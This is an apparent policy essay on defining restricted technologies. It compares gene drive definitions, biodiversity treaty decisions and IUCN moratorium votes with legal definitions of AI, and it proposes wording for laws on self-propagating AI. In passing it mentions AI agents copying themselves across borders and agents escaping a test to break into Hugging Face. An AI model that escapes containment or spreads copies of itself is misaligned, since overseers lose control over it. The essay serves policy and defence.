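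The committee agreed on a new definition in November 2018 and put it on the website immediately, because teams were already planning their next projects. The new definition (iGEM, 2018) began with a gene drive's purpose, to "bias the inheritance frequency of a genetic marker in an organism's progeny". It required the gene for the cutting protein to be at a specific site, with some means of directing the protein to its target. To address the mistaken declarations, it excluded random insertion and somatic cell lines that cannot reproduce sexually.

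"Purpose" was a risky word to choose, and "effect" would have avoided the problem. Millett and colleagues themselves warn that researchers in unrelated fields might make a gene drive unintentionally, and such a researcher could say the work had a different purpose.

The revised text could also miss some drives. It lists several types of protein that cut or rearrange DNA, but a Medea drive, which spreads by killing offspring that do not inherit it, does not need one. A team that read the list as complete might have concluded that a Medea drive needed no permission. Millett and colleagues noticed this risk while writing about the policy and added the words "not limited to". They print those words as part of the 2019 definition, but the archived copy of iGEM's *Safety Policies* (2019) does not contain them.

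By the time Millett and colleagues wrote, no team had declared a gene drive project under the new definition. Better wording may be only part of the reason. Getting permission involves extra paperwork and a call with experts, which may put students off, and every year some teams do not know the rules. The old definition's mistakes also did little harm, because the committee could look at a project and tell the team that the rule did not apply. If a criminal statute used the same wording, a company might abandon lawful research because it could not be sure the research was legal.

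### How a few words change what an AI law covers

Legislators have had similar trouble with the term "artificial intelligence". *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, compares influential legal definitions and traces how drafters copied and altered them.

A definition that works for one purpose may fail when a drafter copies it for another. The 2018 US defence authorisation act defined AI very broadly, which helped the Pentagon coordinate and fund its projects. In the handbook, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute reports that this breadth caused problems when others applied the definition to regulation, which needs more precision. Alphey and colleagues wrote their definition of gene drive to help people communicate, so a legislature that copied it into a ban would run the same risk.

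In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision says "explicit or implicit objectives". This change could matter if an AI agent began to copy itself without anyone telling it to. Its developer could argue under the older wording that no human had defined that objective, so the agent was not legally an AI system while copying itself, but that argument is much harder to make under the newer wording.

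The 2023 revision also says that an AI system "infers" how to generate its outputs. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, argues in the handbook that programs following fixed rules do not infer, so the definition excludes some software that people call AI while covering traditional weather forecasting. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, concludes that a nearly identical sentence in Colorado's AI Act does cover rule-based systems. Since these two experts read "infers" in opposite ways, a court could adopt either reading.

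Small changes in wording about human involvement can affect whether a law covers a spreadsheet. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill that did not pass, would have covered software whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted a narrower test, which covers only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making.

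A manager might use a spreadsheet to rank job applicants and then read their files before choosing one. The spreadsheet meets the 2022 bill's definition because the ranking is one basis for the choice. It falls outside California's definition if the manager knows how to interpret the ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to choose someone else. If the manager just hires the top-ranked applicant, California's definition also covers the spreadsheet.

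The same distinction matters for AI systems that copy themselves. If a law covers only copying "without human involvement", an operator could escape it by paying someone to click "approve" for every copy. California's approach suggests counting a person's involvement only if that person understands what the system is about to do, examines it, and can stop it.

A name can also suggest a different class from the one its definition covers. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model", which describes how widely a model can be used. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, instead used "dual-use foundation model", taking "dual-use" from controls on technologies with both peaceful and military uses. Almost any capable model is dual-use in the ordinary sense, but the order's definition required a serious risk to security, the economy or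 public health, such as help with weapons, powerful cyberattacks or the evasion of human control. Ranjit Singh, of the research institute Data & Society, writes in the handbook that civil rights and labour groups criticised this focus on national security because it left surveillance and discrimination to weaker parts of policy.

### Names for AI systems that spread

Four terms come up often in discussions of AI systems that might escape control, and all would be poor names for a restricted class.

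"Self-replicating" is as ambiguous as "gene drive", although it sounds technical and neutral. Air and colleagues and *Self-Replicating Language Models* use it for quite different things. In its ordinary sense, the term also covers an updater that installs itself on every computer in an office.

The term "autonomous replication" requires that the system act alone, but this does not exclude ordinary software, since a nightly backup also runs without anyone present. The term may even exclude dangerous systems. A person had told the agents in Air and colleagues' experiment to copy models, so a defence lawyer could argue that the agents were following orders and were therefore not autonomous.

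"Rogue" makes that problem worse because it implies disobedience, and an AI system that spreads on a criminal's instructions is obeying its user. The word also invites argument about what the system wanted, which no inspector can measure. Several contributors to the handbook criticise legal language that treats software as if it had a mind. The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act dropped "makes a decision" from its definition partly for this reason. The 2023 executive order came closer to a usable test when it referred to evading human oversight by "deception or obfuscation", since investigators can at least look for false reports and deleted logs.

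"Superintelligence" has a different fault. Writers on AI safety generally use it for AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, regardless of whether the AI can spread or be withdrawn. A ban on superintelligence would not apply to Qwen3.6-27B, which can copy itself across borders but is far from superintelligent.

Alarming words can distort a restriction as much as reassuring ones. Wells and Steinbrecher feared that "natural" associations would make regulators too relaxed about gene drives. Using "rogue" in an AI restriction could alarm the public too much. It could also give companies an easy defence, because a developer can sincerely say that its well-behaved model is not rogue.

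"Self-propagating AI system" is a better name because it describes what happens without implying disobedience or great intelligence. It still needs a definition specifying what spreads and whose permission counts. A drafter who wants no associations could write "covered system", as the Algorithmic Accountability Act calls the companies it regulates "covered entities". But nobody could tell from that name what the law is about, and journalists would probably supply a more colourful one.

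A law may not need to name a class of AI. Nicholas Garcia, one of the editors of the handbook, argues that legislators should sometimes regulate conduct or harm directly and leave AI undefined. They could, for example, prohibit anyone from releasing software that installs working copies of itself on computers without their owners' permission. That rule would cover both a simple computer worm and an advanced AI model, and courts would not have to decide whether either was intelligent. A legislature worried about recall would still need a second rule for open-weight models.

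## How the biodiversity treaty described the technologies it restricted

"Engineered gene drive" is a workable name for a restricted class, but a legal text also needs words that draw the boundary. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have had to find such words several times since 2000, for gene drives and for other technologies that worried them. Five of their texts do it in different ways:

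| Text | Words that draw the boundary | Kind of definition | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision V/5 (2000), on sterile seeds | "genetic use restriction technologies" | Capability | Recommendation |
| Cartagena Protocol (2000), on living modified organisms | "novel combination of genetic material"; "modern biotechnology" | Mostly process | Binds its parties |
| Decision X/33 (2010), on geoengineering | "deliberately"; "on a large scale"; "may affect biodiversity" | Effect, with a test of intention | Guidance for governments to consider |
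| Decision XIII/17 (2016), on synthetic biology | "new dimension of modern biotechnology" | Loosely process | Starting point for discussion |
| Guidance on gene drives (2024) | living modified organisms "containing engineered gene drives" | Process and capability | Voluntary |

### Sterile seeds

Genetic use restriction technologies limit how people can use a plant. Variety-specific ones, which critics called "Terminator technology", make the harvested seeds sterile, so farmers have to buy new seeds every year. Trait-specific ones leave the plant fertile, but a useful trait such as pest resistance works only if the farmer applies a particular chemical.

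The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)* reproduces decision V/5, in which the parties to the convention named these technologies but did not define them. The parties recommended that governments not approve products containing the technologies for field tests until scientific data could justify the tests, or for commercial use until strictly controlled assessments of the ecological, social and health effects had been carried out.

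The name is capability-based because it describes what the technology does, regardless of the method used. A new gene-editing technique for making seeds sterile would be covered without an amendment. Read literally, though, the name also covers hybrid maize, which farmers buy again each year because saved seed grows poorly. This vagueness did little harm because nobody thought the parties meant hybrid maize, and a recommendation carries no penalties.

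A ban needs a more precise definition. Brazil's 2005 biosafety law prohibits these technologies, and its definition covers genetically modified plants with sterile reproductive structures and genetic changes that let an outside chemical switch fertility on or off. The definition clearly excludes hybrid maize, but it also excludes trait-specific technologies that do not affect fertility.

The function that the parties named can also reduce risk. In the same decision, they asked for studies of how variety-specific technologies might limit gene flow, the movement of genes from crops into other plants. Legislators regulating AI could face the same conflict. To stop companies from locking customers out, they might ban features that let a company disable a model remotely, but that would also ban a tool for recalling stolen copies.

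People disagreed from the start about what to call the decision. *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), a report in the conservation journal *Oryx*, said it called for a moratorium. ETC Group (2000), which campaigned against the technology, complained that the parties had adopted a recommendation instead of a ban. Campaigners later called it a moratorium too. World Rainforest Movement's *UN Convention on Biological Diversity*, for example, reported that the parties upheld "the moratorium" in 2006.

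No company had put sterile-seed crops of this kind on the market by the early 2020s, which is in line with the recommendation. It is hard to say how much the recommendation contributed, because Monsanto, then one of the largest seed companies, had already promised in 1999, after a public outcry, not to commercialise them.

### Geoengineering

Climate geoengineering means deliberately intervening in the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The parties' guidance in paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33 is that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks have been properly considered.

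A footnote provisionally defines the covered technologies as any that deliberately reduce the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, or increase the removal of carbon from the atmosphere, "on a large scale" and that may affect biodiversity. The definition is based mainly on effects, but the word "deliberately" adds a test of intention, which excludes unintended effects such as factory smoke dimming the sunlight.

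The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity never specified how large "large scale" is. Planting forests across a whole region deliberately removes carbon and may affect biodiversity, so it fits the definition. Yet the parties also encourage governments to use ecosystems to limit climate change, and they did so again in 2016.

It is unclear whether "on a large scale", which comes after the words on carbon, limits only carbon removal or the dimming of sunlight as well. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico that carried small amounts of sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles. The launches were too small to count as geoengineering if the phrase limits both methods, but if it limits only carbon removal, they counted as long as they might affect biodiversity.

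The definition excludes the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the atmosphere. It therefore covers a large plant that takes carbon dioxide out of the open air, but not a power station that traps the gas in its chimney. According to ETC Group, Bolivia stated that leaving carbon capture out of the definition did not mean endorsing it. A legislature can keep people from reading an exclusion as approval by saying in the law that exclusion means only that this rule does not apply.

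The parties also made an exception for small scientific studies in a controlled setting, provided that the studies are needed to gather specific data and follow a thorough assessment of their environmental impact. This exception may have no effect, because if the definition covers only large-scale activities that may affect biodiversity, most small experiments already fall outside it and do not have to meet the conditions. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), takes the view that the smallest experiments are generally not covered. A drafter who wants to impose conditions on small experiments has to make sure that the definition covers them.

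The footnote was meant to last only until the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had a more precise definition. A paper for their next meeting, in 2012, described agreed terminology as crucial, particularly for regulation. At that meeting, the parties listed the 2010 wording alongside other descriptions of geoengineering and left the definition open. They reaffirmed paragraph 8(w) as recently as 2024.

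The treaty's own documents suggest that X/33 is weaker than the de facto moratorium many people call it. Paragraph 8 begins by inviting governments "to consider the guidance below", so a government can consider the guidance and reject it while still doing what the parties invited it to do. A later paper for the scientific advisers of the Convention on Biological Diversity also calls 8(w) guidance. By contrast, the Umweltbundesamt uses the word "moratorium", and ETC Group (2024) describes the decision as a call for a moratorium on all deployment.

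Few governments reported acting on the decision. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* lists replies from only five: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. In 2012 a company spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off western Canada to feed plankton, which absorb carbon. The company said it wanted to restore salmon, although it also hoped to sell carbon credits. Its explanation shows how easily a developer can dispute a word like "deliberately". Nobody is known to have tried to cool the planet on a very large scale, but high costs and public opposition could explain that even if the decision had no effect.

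### Living modified organisms

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* has a much firmer boundary. Article 3 defines a living modified organism (LMO) as one with a "novel combination of genetic material" obtained by using "modern biotechnology". Modern biotechnology means working with DNA or RNA outside the organism, or fusing cells from different taxonomic families. The technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and must not be one used in traditional breeding.

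An organism that fails either test is not an LMO. A new rose produced by crossing two old ones has a novel combination of genes but fails the test of technique. If a laboratory edits a plant to match a wild relative exactly, the plant may pass the test of technique but fail the test of novelty. Governments disagree about how to treat such plants.

A mosquito with a CRISPR gene drive passes both tests. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Study on risk assessment* (2020), which two consultants wrote for the treaty's secretariat, confirms that organisms with engineered gene drives result from modern biotechnology as the Protocol defines it. An organism that a laboratory accidentally gave a gene drive also passes, because neither test requires intent, but wild mice with a natural drive do not.

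The definition depends mostly on how an organism was made and little on whether it can spread. A "living organism" is anything biological that can transfer or replicate genetic material, and the Protocol expressly includes sterile organisms, so a sterile modified plant is an LMO. The definition would be far too broad for a ban on things that spread, but regulators can pick out narrower classes within it.

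The Protocol is binding, and the World Health Organization counted at least 172 countries whose national biosafety laws derive from it. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by employees of the chemical and seed company BASF, notes that for most of the past three decades regulators applied these procedures mainly to crops. The review criticises the treaty's focus on precaution but treats the Protocol as the established basis for regulation.

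The word "living" also creates borderline cases. In 2015 a group of experts working under the Convention agreed that a DNA molecule is not alive and so falls outside the Protocol. The complete DNA of a gene drive in a test tube is therefore not an LMO, although the animal that receives it will be. A file of model weights is a close parallel in AI, because it does nothing until someone runs it. A definition limited to running AI systems would not cover the file that people download and share.

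### Synthetic biology, and what "some" means

"Synthetic biology" is a loose name for newer and more ambitious kinds of genetic engineering, such as building a whole genome from chemicals. The same expert group had "inclusion and exclusion criteria" for it on its agenda. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2015) gives no such criteria, and instead describes synthetic biology in one sentence as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology" that makes it easier and faster to understand, design, make or modify genetic material and living things.

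This sentence would not work as the boundary of a ban. It gives no way to tell a "further development" of biotechnology from biotechnology itself, and the experts acknowledged that the two overlap. It also includes "understanding", so a hospital that buys a faster DNA sequencer to study an infection might be doing synthetic biology. And because it describes a whole field of work, a company could not tell from it which organisms it may not make or which acts it may not perform.

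The same breadth made the definition a good basis for discussion. Delegates who disagreed about regulation could all accept it, and if it covered something irrelevant, they lost only a little meeting time. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity acknowledged the definition in decision XIII/17 and called it "useful as a starting point" for scientific and technical discussions. They used it that way, and work on synthetic biology under the treaty has continued for a decade.

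The parties did not rely on it to decide what the law covered. They asked the experts to look for organisms made by synthetic biology that were not LMOs, so coverage depended on the Protocol's definition of an LMO. They also noted that it was unclear whether some organisms still in early research would count as LMOs, or whether some creations would count as living.

Decision XIII/17 also contains an early reference to gene drives. In 2014 the parties had urged governments to take a precautionary approach to synthetic biology, and in this decision they noted that the advice "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives". The word "can" weakens the advice, and the parties did not say which organisms they meant by "some". A government about to approve a gene drive mosquito could decide that the advice did not cover it, and a neighbouring country could just as reasonably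 disagree.

Still, the word "some" was useful in this sentence, because the parties had written "gene drives" without "engineered". Under the broad meaning that Alphey and colleagues later proposed, natural transposons are gene drives too, and a great many genetically modified plants carry them. Without "some", the advice would have applied to ordinary modified maize. The parties avoided that result without agreeing on a definition, but in a criminal law the word would leave people unable to tell what was forbidden. Later texts, such as decision 14/19 of 2018, use the phrase "engineered gene drives".

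### The 2024 guidance on gene drives

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2025) gives the most precise treatment of gene drives, but it has very little legal force. In 2022 the parties to the Protocol asked a new group of experts for guidance on assessing the risks of LMOs with engineered gene drives, especially mosquitoes. The experts finished in early 2024, and the secretariat then published their work.

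The experts defined the class as a subset of one that already existed. They copied the Protocol's definition of a living modified organism (LMO) word for word, then narrowed it to LMOs that contain an engineered gene drive. They adapted their definition of "engineered gene drive" partly from Alphey and colleagues. They did not have to argue again about natural drives or what counts as genetic engineering, because the Protocol had settled both. The class also fits into biosafety laws that most countries already have.

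The experts' description of the gene drive itself is less consistent. The introduction uses the familiar description, that a drive is inherited more than half of the time, but an annex lists underdominance, a threshold design that does not fit that description. A footnote mentions similar systems in bacteria, which do not reproduce sexually. The experts warned that their list of terms was not a list of "definitive definitions".

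Such gaps matter little in guidance. The Protocol's ordinary rules on risk assessment apply to any mosquito that is an LMO, even if it is misclassified as having or lacking a gene drive. Under a ban on engineered gene drives, the same mistake would determine whether a release was a crime.

The guidance also covers self-limiting designs, which seems sensible because the experts cite evidence that split drives may last longer than their designers intended and behave like full gene drives.

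In October 2024 the parties to the Protocol welcomed the guidance and invited governments to use it (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Risk assessment and risk management*, 2024). The word "welcomed" was a compromise between parties that wanted to endorse the guidance and others that wanted only to acknowledge it, according to Eva Sirinathsinghji's *Driving Harm, Reversing Precaution?* (2026). Sirinathsinghji works with Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, and was one of the experts.

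She objects mainly to the guidance's assessment method, in which assessors write out plausible chains of events that could lead from a release to harm, then test those chains. She argues that this could miss effects nobody expected, and that developers could influence which chains the assessors choose. The guidance itself states that no risk assessment can describe dangers nobody has thought of. The choice of LMOs as the starting class seems to have caused much less trouble.

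When the experts finished their work, regulators still had no real release on which to try the guidance.

Defining a new class as part of an older one also leaves out anything the older one omits. The experts mention field studies in Australia, Vietnam and Indonesia that released mosquitoes infected with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that can spread through a mosquito population much as a gene drive does. The World Health Organization considered these mosquitoes impossible to recall, but regulators did not treat them as genetically modified, so a restriction that applies only to LMOs would not have covered them.

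An AI law could use the same method by restricting any "general-purpose AI model", a class European law already defines, that can install working copies of itself on other people's computers. The drafter would avoid much of the argument about what AI is. But the law would not cover a small, specialised program that spread just as well, just as the Protocol does not cover the *Wolbachia* mosquitoes.

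## Why the calls for a gene drive moratorium failed

Governments accepted loose wording on sterile seeds and geoengineering, but campaigners have tried three times to get a moratorium on gene drives and failed each time. Each attempt had a different restricted class:

| Attempt | What the moratorium would have stopped | Main opponents | What was adopted instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancún, 2016 | Field trials and some laboratory research | Gene drive researchers | Advice to be cautious |
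| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2018 | Releases and, in one version, experiments | African states, researchers, the Royal Society | Conditions for releases (decision 14/19) |
| Abu Dhabi, 2025 | Releases of modified wild organisms able to replicate and transmit, and of gene-silencing products | Conservation groups that want to use biotechnology | A policy of judging each case separately (Motion 87) |

### Cancún, 2016

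When the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Mexico in December 2016, a coalition of environmental groups asked them to freeze gene drive field trials and some laboratory work. Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* reports that some countries supported the freeze. The campaigners included laboratory work because they thought an accidental release would be too serious to risk before safeguards and international rules existed.

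The proposed moratorium was easier to attack because it covered laboratory research. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a moratorium would block the research needed to decide whether and how to go ahead. Researchers were using laboratory worms, for example, to test whether a drive could be confined to one area. A moratorium on such work could have delayed designs that would make gene drives less dangerous.

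Andrea Crisanti, who later helped write the 2020 definition of gene drive, was more worried about money and field tests. He worked on Target Malaria, a project that had attracted tens of millions of dollars and hoped to start field trials in Africa as early as 2024. He feared that a moratorium would scare away funders.

The parties rejected the moratorium and advised caution in decision XIII/17. Kevin Esvelt had also opposed the moratorium, but he wanted governments to require more openness, for instance through a compulsory register of gene drive work. He didn't get that requirement, and he called the result "a victory for the status quo".

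### Sharm el-Sheikh, 2018

The campaigners tried again two years later in Egypt, with support from hundreds of organisations. They may not all have wanted the same thing. Legal Planet quotes a demand to halt "gene drive releases and experimentation", while ETC Group's *United Nations Hits the Brakes on Gene Drives* (2018) describes a campaign against environmental releases. The first would also have stopped laboratory work, unless "experimentation" meant only field experiments. ETC Group lists Caribbean countries among the supporters of a moratorium.

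More than 100 researchers, the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and the African Union replied that restrictive language would hold back valuable research. African states then persuaded the other parties to reject wording that resembled a moratorium. Most malaria deaths occur in Africa, so these governments had more to lose than most if the research stopped. African campaigners disagreed, and Mariann Bassey-Orovwuje of Friends of the Earth Africa said Africans did not want to be "lab rats" for the technology.

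In decision 14/19 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parties called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider introducing organisms with engineered gene drives into the environment only when:

- somebody has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case;
- measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, "as appropriate";
- the government has "sought or obtained" the consent or involvement of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, "where appropriate" and in line with national circumstances and law.

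The conditions apply to experimental releases as well as to full-scale ones.

People on both sides claimed that the decision supported them. ETC Group said that governments now had to seek the approval of affected communities before considering any release. Its co-director Jim Thomas said the decision was "not a formal moratorium, but it gets pretty close" (*Nature*, quoted in Grens, *No Ban on Gene Drives*). Grens reports that others took it as permission to pursue releases. Legal Planet's Jesse Reynolds saw no restrictive language in it. The farmers' movement La Via Campesina, which wanted a moratorium, regretted that the parties had not clearly adopted one.

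The wording fits the permissive reading better. "Sought or obtained" means that a government can ask a community, hear it refuse, and still meet the condition. "Where appropriate" lets the government decide whether to ask at all. Thomas also said that the parties had written only about the risks of gene drives, but in paragraph 13 they asked governments to share assessments of potential benefits too, including those of specific gene drive applications.

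A strict government could still turn the consent condition into something close to a ban. ETC Group pointed to new research suggesting that winds may routinely carry malaria mosquitoes long distances across Africa. If everyone those mosquitoes might reach is "potentially affected", a developer would have to consult much of the continent. The decision's restrictiveness therefore depends largely on how strictly a government chooses to apply it.

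ETC Group also predicted that releases would have to wait years for official guidance on risk assessment. The guidance took until 2024, and nobody released a gene drive before then. But the parties had said only that such guidance "may be useful", and no project is known to have been ready for release and waiting for it.

### Abu Dhabi, 2025

The third attempt took place at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which has more than 1,500 members, including governments, public agencies, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. Its votes do not bind any country, but according to the abstract of *Would a ban on genetic engineering of wildlife hamper conservation?* (Le Page, 2025), they can influence funding and national laws.

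IUCN members considered two motions. Motion 87 was a synthetic biology policy that IUCN had spent years preparing. Under the policy, members should judge each use separately, and IUCN (2025) insists that it neither supports nor opposes the technology. The policy uses the Convention on Biological Diversity's broad definition of synthetic biology.

Motion 133 would have added a moratorium. The French pollinator charity POLLINIS proposed it, with an organisation representing Indigenous peoples of the Amazon and other co-sponsors from Benin, Canada, Germany, Pakistan and Switzerland. More than 90 non-governmental organisations backed the call, according to Save Our Seeds' *No “Undo Button” for Nature* (2025). In their explanatory note in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), the sponsors argue that case-by-case assessment is not enough for gene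 drives and self-spreading vaccines because nobody can recall them if the assessment is wrong.

#### How the wording changed

The sponsors submitted their first draft in April 2025. Members negotiated five more versions in October and finished the last one early on the morning of the vote.

The motion began as a moratorium on synthetic biology involving modified wild organisms or novel genetic elements. That wording would have covered a sterile modified frog, which could not pass on its new genes. In the final draft, members would consider releasing only products that did not involve modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems". The drafters gave organisms with engineered gene drives and modified communities of microbes as examples.

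The new class was narrower, but probably not by much. A chestnut tree with an added gene for disease resistance has no gene drive, but it can reproduce and pass the gene to its seedlings. Read literally, "replication and transmission" covers that tree and almost any other fertile organism. A drafter could have excluded the tree by requiring that the organism pass on the modification more often than ordinary inheritance allows. That wording would need a second part to cover drives that spread by making rivals less fit.

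The proposed moratorium also covered products that disperse DNA or RNA to silence genes, such as a spray that switches off a gene in a pest. Such a spray does not normally copy itself, and its effect fades once spraying stops. Including these products made the proposal harder to defend as a restriction on things that spread or that nobody can recall.

A separate paragraph supported contained research on synthetic biology, including vaccines, but not the release of vaccines "intended to be self-spreading or transmissible between hosts". A self-spreading vaccine is typically a modified virus that passes between animals and makes each one immune. Because of the word "intended", the paragraph would not cover a vaccine that spread by accident.

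The final IUCN draft was also inconsistent about when the moratorium would end. The main paragraph would have kept it in place until IUCN's congress, which meets every four years, voted to lift it. A proposed addition to the introduction instead suggested waiting until "robust risk assessment frameworks" existed. But another part of the introduction stated that existing agreements and guidance "already provide a framework" for assessing the risks. A developer could therefore have argued that the second condition had been met before the moratorium began.

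#### The votes

The members approved Motion 87 on October 14. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) puts the majority at 88%. Revive & Restore, an American organisation that funds biotechnology for conservation, campaigned for the policy. Beyond GM, a group that campaigned against the policy, found that 17 of the 19 British members that voted supported it, a similar share.

Motion 133 came up the next day. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress* (2025) records that Minderoo, an Australian member, tried to have it ruled out of order, arguing that it contradicted decision 14/19. This argument was weak because the parties had set conditions for considering a release but had not obliged anyone to allow one, so IUCN could recommend something stricter. Four other members argued against Minderoo, and the assembly narrowly voted to end the debate.

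The members then approved five amendments, which seem to match the bracketed passages in the final draft. One renamed the moratorium a "precautionary deferment". Another removed a statement that engineering wild species is incompatible with conservation and instead acknowledged that members disagreed about this. The amended motion still failed.

An IUCN motion needs a majority in each of two chambers, one for governments and public bodies and the other for non-governmental organisations, according to Comité français de l'UICN's *Congrès mondial de l'Union internationale pour la conservation de la nature* (2025). IUCN's *9th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists Motion 133 as "Not approved", and both the French committee and Earth Negotiations Bulletin describe the result as narrow. *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), a Beyond GM article published by GMWatch, reports a defeat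 by one vote but does not name the chamber, and a motion can lose by one vote in one chamber after winning easily in the other.

Many members probably voted for both motions. About half the chamber where Motion 133 narrowly failed supported it. If 88% of that chamber had supported Motion 87, and the same members voted both times, at least 38% must have supported both. These members apparently agreed with the sponsors that a moratorium could be compatible with a case-by-case policy.

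### Would a narrower class have passed?

These campaigns may have failed because they tried to restrict too much. The 2025 vote is the best evidence. Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society, quoted in Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*, objected that the pause would rule out tools that could protect people and wildlife. Revive & Restore, which had its own projects at stake, called the motion a "blanket moratorium". A moratorium limited to self-sustaining gene drives would not have covered most of these projects, including work on modified corals, frogs and trees. If the motion really failed by one vote, persuading a single opponent could have changed the result.

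But IUCN's members have passed broader moratoria before. In 2004 they called for a moratorium on further releases of all genetically modified organisms, a much larger class than the moratorium they rejected in 2025 would have covered. In 2021 they supported a moratorium on deep-sea mining. Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining receives a resounding rejection from conservation authorities* gives the votes as 81 to 18 among governments and agencies and 577 to 32 among non-governmental organisations.

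By 2025, some conservationists wanted to use the technology themselves. Few had any use for modified organisms in 2004, and hardly any conservation group needs deep-sea mining. A broad class of technology is easier to restrict when the people voting don't plan to use anything in it.

The campaigners had also dropped their most criticised demand by 2025. Motion 133 expressly allowed contained research, so Oye's 2016 objection no longer applied, but the motion still failed. The comparison is imperfect because the voters and voting rules were different.

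#### Malaria control

Narrowing the covered class does not reduce opposition to a moratorium if the class still includes what its opponents care about most. Target Malaria wants to use gene drives because they spread by themselves. A moratorium on only self-sustaining drives would still have stopped its main plan, and African states would have had the same reason to oppose it in 2018.

An exemption for malaria control might have won those states over. But it would have exempted one of the best-funded and most advanced gene drive projects and allowed a release that campaigners especially wanted to prevent. No definition could have settled the two sides' disagreement about whether anyone should release gene drive mosquitoes.

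#### Research funding

Fear of losing funding made the restriction's name matter as well as its scope. A funder who hears that the world's governments have declared a moratorium on gene drives may not read the clause that exempts laboratories. Crisanti's concern about funders in 2016 is therefore understandable, even though a decision of the parties would have had little legal force. Changing the name late did not help in 2025, since Revive & Restore kept calling Motion 133 a blanket moratorium after the vote.

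No one knows how much funding a moratorium would have cost. Crisanti and Revive & Restore both had an interest in predicting a large loss, and neither prediction has been tested.

#### Sovereignty

Governments also wanted to decide for themselves. The parties wrote respect for "national circumstances and legislation" into decision 14/19. A moratorium would have let other countries that had doubts delay a project that an African government wanted.

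A government can also stop a project without an international moratorium. In August 2025 a non-profit group released 16,000 modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso for malaria research, and the authorities shut the project down a week later, according to Grist. These mosquitoes had no gene drive. If they had carried a self-sustaining one, a week might have been too late to stop it from spreading. Sovereignty is therefore an argument both for and against a moratorium, because a government that approves a gene drive may also be deciding for neighbouring countries that had no say in the approval.

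#### Consensus rules

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopt decisions by consensus because they have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance. A determined group of states can therefore block a moratorium even if most others want it. In 2018, the African states' opposition would probably have been enough to block one, however carefully the campaigners had defined the technology it would cover.

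The need for consensus also helps explain the qualifications in decision 14/19. Each "where appropriate" let a doubtful government accept the sentence containing it without giving up much. But the need for consensus cannot explain the defeat in Abu Dhabi, where the sponsors needed only a majority in each chamber.

The claim that a moratorium on a narrower class would have passed is therefore weak for 2018 but plausible for 2025. In 2016, excluding laboratory research from the moratorium would have answered one serious objection, but not Crisanti's fears about field tests. How strict the restriction was seems to have mattered more than how broad the class was. Decision 14/19 covers every organism with an engineered gene drive, including self-limiting ones, but governments accepted it because it still let them approve releases.

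### Restricting an act instead of a technology

The three conditions in Decision 14/19 apply to "introducing" gene drive organisms into the environment, not to gene drives themselves. A laboratory can build a gene drive, study it in cages and publish the results without meeting any of the conditions. This removed the objection that had most damaged the campaigners' case in 2016, that a moratorium would stop the research needed to judge and reduce the risks.

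A planned release is also easier to regulate than the technology itself, because it has a place, a date and somebody in charge, while inspectors would struggle to find every laboratory that has the equipment to make a gene drive. Most countries already require permission to release genetically modified organisms, so officials can add the new conditions to an existing procedure. The parties had to agree only on what a government should do before releasing a gene drive, not on whether gene drives are good or bad.

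A proposal that restricts only an act can still fail. Motion 133, like decision 14/19, applied to releases and left contained research alone. But a developer could meet the conditions in decision 14/19 by doing more work, whereas under Motion 133 it would have had to wait for IUCN's members to vote again.

The word "introducing" leaves some cases unclear. The parties did not say whether a large outdoor cage that mosquitoes might escape from counts as part of the environment or as containment. A mosquito that flies across a border raises another problem, because nobody in the second country has introduced anything.

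Accidents are the most serious gap. The three conditions apply only when someone is considering introducing an organism, so they don't cover a gene drive mosquito that escapes from a laboratory. In paragraph 12, the parties separately called for measures to prevent or minimise harm from organisms in contained use, including ways to detect and monitor them. But they set no conditions that a laboratory must meet before it starts work, even though an escaped organism could spread as far as one released on purpose.

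An AI law limited to "releasing" a self-propagating system would have the same gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, and OpenAI had not released them. A legislature that restricts release therefore also needs a containment rule that applies while the developer is still building and testing the system.

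## Defining the class by what a system can do

Rules on containment and rules on release must both specify which systems they cover. One way is to use a capability-based definition, which identifies systems by what they can do.

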